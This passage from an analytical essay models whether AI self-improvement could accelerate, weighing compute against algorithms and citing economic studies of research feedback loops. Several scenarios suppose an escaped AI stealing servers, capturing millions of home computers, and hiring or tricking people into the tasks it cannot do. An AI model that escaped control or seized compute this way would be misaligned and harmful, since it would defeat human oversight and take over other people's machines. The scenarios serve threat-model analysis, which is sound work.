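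Another possibility is that some improvements work only on a large scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example in which an AI's capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of its algorithms and *T* is the compute used to train it. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 100, and better algorithms add nothing. Raising *T* to 100 increases capability a hundredfold, to 10,000. Once *T* exceeds 100, better algorithms also increase capability.

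Some evidence supports a milder version of this. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that better algorithms reduced the compute needed for a given result about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales but only 1.5-fold at small ones. However, researchers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they expected to have more compute every year. An AI that expected to stay on a small cluster could look for methods that work well at that scale.

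Even if *k* is above 1, compute may not determine how fast improvements multiply. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006 and doubled its neutrons every two minutes, because about 0.6% of them came out late. If those neutrons had come out immediately, the pile would have doubled its neutrons every tenth of a second with the same *k*. An AI has a similar delay whenever an improvement takes effect only after a new model is trained.

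In Burtsev's model, the effect of an improvement can grow by at most a factor of *k* in each development cycle, however much compute the AI has. If *k* is 1.5 and a cycle takes three months, the limit is about fivefold a year. An AI on 1,250 stolen servers would need more than three years to train a frontier model, so the limit for improvements that depend on a new model would be 1.5-fold in three years. The AI could progress faster on improvements that need no retraining, such as better software for running its copies. A leading developer might raise the limit by using extra compute to shorten its training runs.

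### When the AI's work also buys hardware

So far the hardware has made one jump and then stayed the same. Suppose instead that the AI with *e* = √*s* also sells its work and spends the income on chips, so that *h* grows at the rate *h* × *e*. If *h* and *s* both start at 1, they stay equal. Doublings of *e* now take 1, 0.5 and 0.25 time units instead of 2, 4 and 8, and in the equation *e* becomes infinite after 2 units. Growth speeds up because better software earns more money per chip, which buys more chips to do more research, even though the software feedback is no stronger than before.

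This requires someone to keep selling hardware to the AI at the same price. If the AI starts with a thousandth of the world's compute, it will own all of it after about 1.94 time units, and its software will be about 32 times as efficient. Its efficiency doublings will then slow down, returning to their original pace after about five more. If manufacturers can only double the AI's hardware once a year, its efficiency will eventually double once a year too, without slowing down or speeding up.

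Cunningham and colleagues have a more general model, in which AI progress accelerates by itself if the strengths of several feedback loops add up to more than 1. In one loop, better AI helps to find better algorithms. In others, better AI earns money that pays for compute and data. They point out that the revenue loop is plainly already operating in individual AI companies.

A single theft of computers, however large, increases *h* once, and the AI then follows the same curve faster. This is not a feedback loop, but a series of thefts could form one if the captured machines helped the AI capture more, as in the hacking-threshold argument.

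### Diminishing returns to parallel work

Ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. Economists often allow for this by raising research effort to a power *λ* between 0 and 1. Shulman's equation then becomes d*s*/d*t* = (*h* · *e*)^*λ*, and ten times the hardware makes research 10^*λ* times as fast.

In *Hard takeoff*, Yudkowsky guesses that 10,000 times the computing power might make an AI improve ten times as fast. If the speed of improvement grows as a fixed power of compute, the exponent is 0.25, and ten times the compute makes the AI improve only about 1.8 times as fast. If each tenfold increase in compute instead added the same amount of speed, the first would make it improve 3.25 times as fast.

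The table shows the speedups that some of the compute jumps estimated earlier would give under Yudkowsky's exponent and under a more generous one of 0.5, which makes speed rise with the square root of compute.

| Jump | Increase in compute | Speed-up with exponent 0.25 | Speed-up with exponent 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI moves its customers' compute to research | 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 |
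| OpenAI takes over every AI chip in operation at the end of 2025 | 9-fold | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| A laboratory with 1,000 H100s spends $100 million on a month's rental | 34- to 47-fold | 2.4–2.6 | 5.8–6.9 |
| An AI on two servers captures three million home computers, 1% of them with an RTX 4090 | 600-fold | 4.9 | 24 |
| An AI on two servers spreads to 2,000 | 1,000-fold | 5.6 | 32 |
| A project with 1,000 H100s gets the five largest American owners' chips | 11,000-fold | 10 | 105 |

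If OpenAI acquired all the world's AI chips, it could do a year's research in about seven months with the lower exponent and four months with the higher one. That speedup would be a big change for the AI industry, but the research would still take months rather than days.

A low exponent means a leading developer has less to gain from seizing more compute, as sceptics argue, but it also means a rogue AI with much less compute falls behind more slowly. Suppose OpenAI's AI and an escaped one on 2,000 servers ran equally good software. With over a hundred times the compute, OpenAI's would improve about ten times as fast if the exponent were 0.5, but only about three times as fast if it were 0.25. This comparison holds only for research that 2,000 separate servers can do.

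Diminishing returns also make the boost wear off sooner. In the √*s* example with an exponent of 0.5, ten times the hardware makes the AI 3.2 times as fast at first, but it returns to its original pace after 1.1 doublings, compared with 3.3 without diminishing returns.

### Whether compute or ideas hold AI research back

The exponents above are guesses. Several economic studies have used historical data from the AI industry to estimate whether AI could keep speeding up its own research, and where limited compute would slow it down.

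Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that self-improvement could accelerate without any extra hardware, once an AI can do all the work of AI researchers. It cites estimates that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance has halved about every eight months, and that the cost of running a model at a given level has halved about every 3.6 months, partly because hardware got cheaper. Forethought settles on a halving time of about six months for both training and running models. It concludes that software has probably improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown, which would put *k* above 1.

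If Forethought is right, an AI that can do all of this work doesn't need outside compute to start an intelligence explosion, though more chips would speed it up. Forethought accepts that a fixed stock of chips limits how many experiments the AI can run at once, and that training each new model could take months. It thinks the AI might get around both problems, because with better algorithms, experiments and training runs need less compute.

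Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds the odds of an explosion on fixed hardware much closer to even, with one occurring in 49% of his simulations. His model divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that people must do. An explosion requires AI to get more efficient at its own tasks and to take over the remaining ones, both fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. He scores each kind of progress, and both scores must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. His central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and 3.45 for new tasks.

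The amount of hardware does not affect whether these conditions hold, but Tadepalli's model can also be used to estimate how much extra compute would speed up research. Suppose a developer's chips already supply ten times as much research labour as its human staff, and the developer then gets ten times as many chips. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can make up for another, research speeds up by only about 28% if AI can do half of the tasks. People still have to do the other half, so even unlimited compute would not raise research output above 5.9 times what the staff could produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the new chips make research about 6.2 times as fast as before.

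The same jump in compute therefore helps a developer far more if its AI can do nearly everything. An escaped AI would be worse off because it would have no staff. In this model, its research would stop if there were even a few necessary tasks it couldn't do, unless it could get people to do them by hiring or tricking them.

Tadepalli counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so his results leave out the compute they need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure whether more researchers can make up for fewer experiments, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that time, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond to a 1% change in relative prices by changing their ratio of compute to staff by more than 1%,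 the two are substitutes; if they change it by less, each is of limited use without the other.

Whitfill and Wu's basic estimate of the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute is 2.58, which suggests that the two are good substitutes. However, larger models may need larger experiments. When they allow for this, the estimate falls to about −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

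If the basic calculation is right, an AI short of chips could compensate by choosing and designing its experiments better, so outside compute would be helpful but not essential. If the other calculation is right, running more copies of the AI would not speed up research at all, but more compute for experiments could help a great deal. A developer with plenty of AI researchers could do up to ten times as much research by running ten times as many experiments, before any losses from duplication.

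Whitfill and Wu count experiments by dividing a company's research compute by the compute it uses to train its models, so a developer that got ten times as much compute and used ten times as much for both purposes could run no more of these experiments than before. It would have to choose between doing faster research on models of the old size and training a bigger model. Home computers would add very little in either case.

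The data are too weak to decide between the two results. They include only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also assumed that every company always used one unit of research compute for every three of training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate by Epoch AI that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, and that experiments took the rest. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their estimate for frontier experiments could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed over time.

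Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the feedback is now, measuring AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. By their estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. After a rise of 16 points, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them about four times as productive, which is a gain of about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high. A gain this low is reasonable evidence that AI had not passed the threshold by mid-2026. It is not good evidence that AI will stay below the threshold, because they also think the gain per point has been increasing.

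Extra compute could raise the gain per point by letting a developer run more AI researchers. In one version of the calculation, the gain depends on the share of research spending that goes on running AI. With the values Cunningham and colleagues take from earlier work, this share would have to be at least half for the gain to reach 15%. They found almost no data on the share's size, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

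However, a developer could not pass the threshold just by filling new data centres with AI researchers. The calculation uses their share of spending to measure how much their work contributes. If thousands of extra copies had to wait for experiments, each would contribute less, and the feedback could weaken as their number grew.

At 9% a point, the feedback through better algorithms has about 60% of the strength it needs. Using revenue to buy compute and data could supply some of the other 40%, but Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate whether it could supply all of it. They expect the larger economic loops to work more slowly than the one through algorithms.
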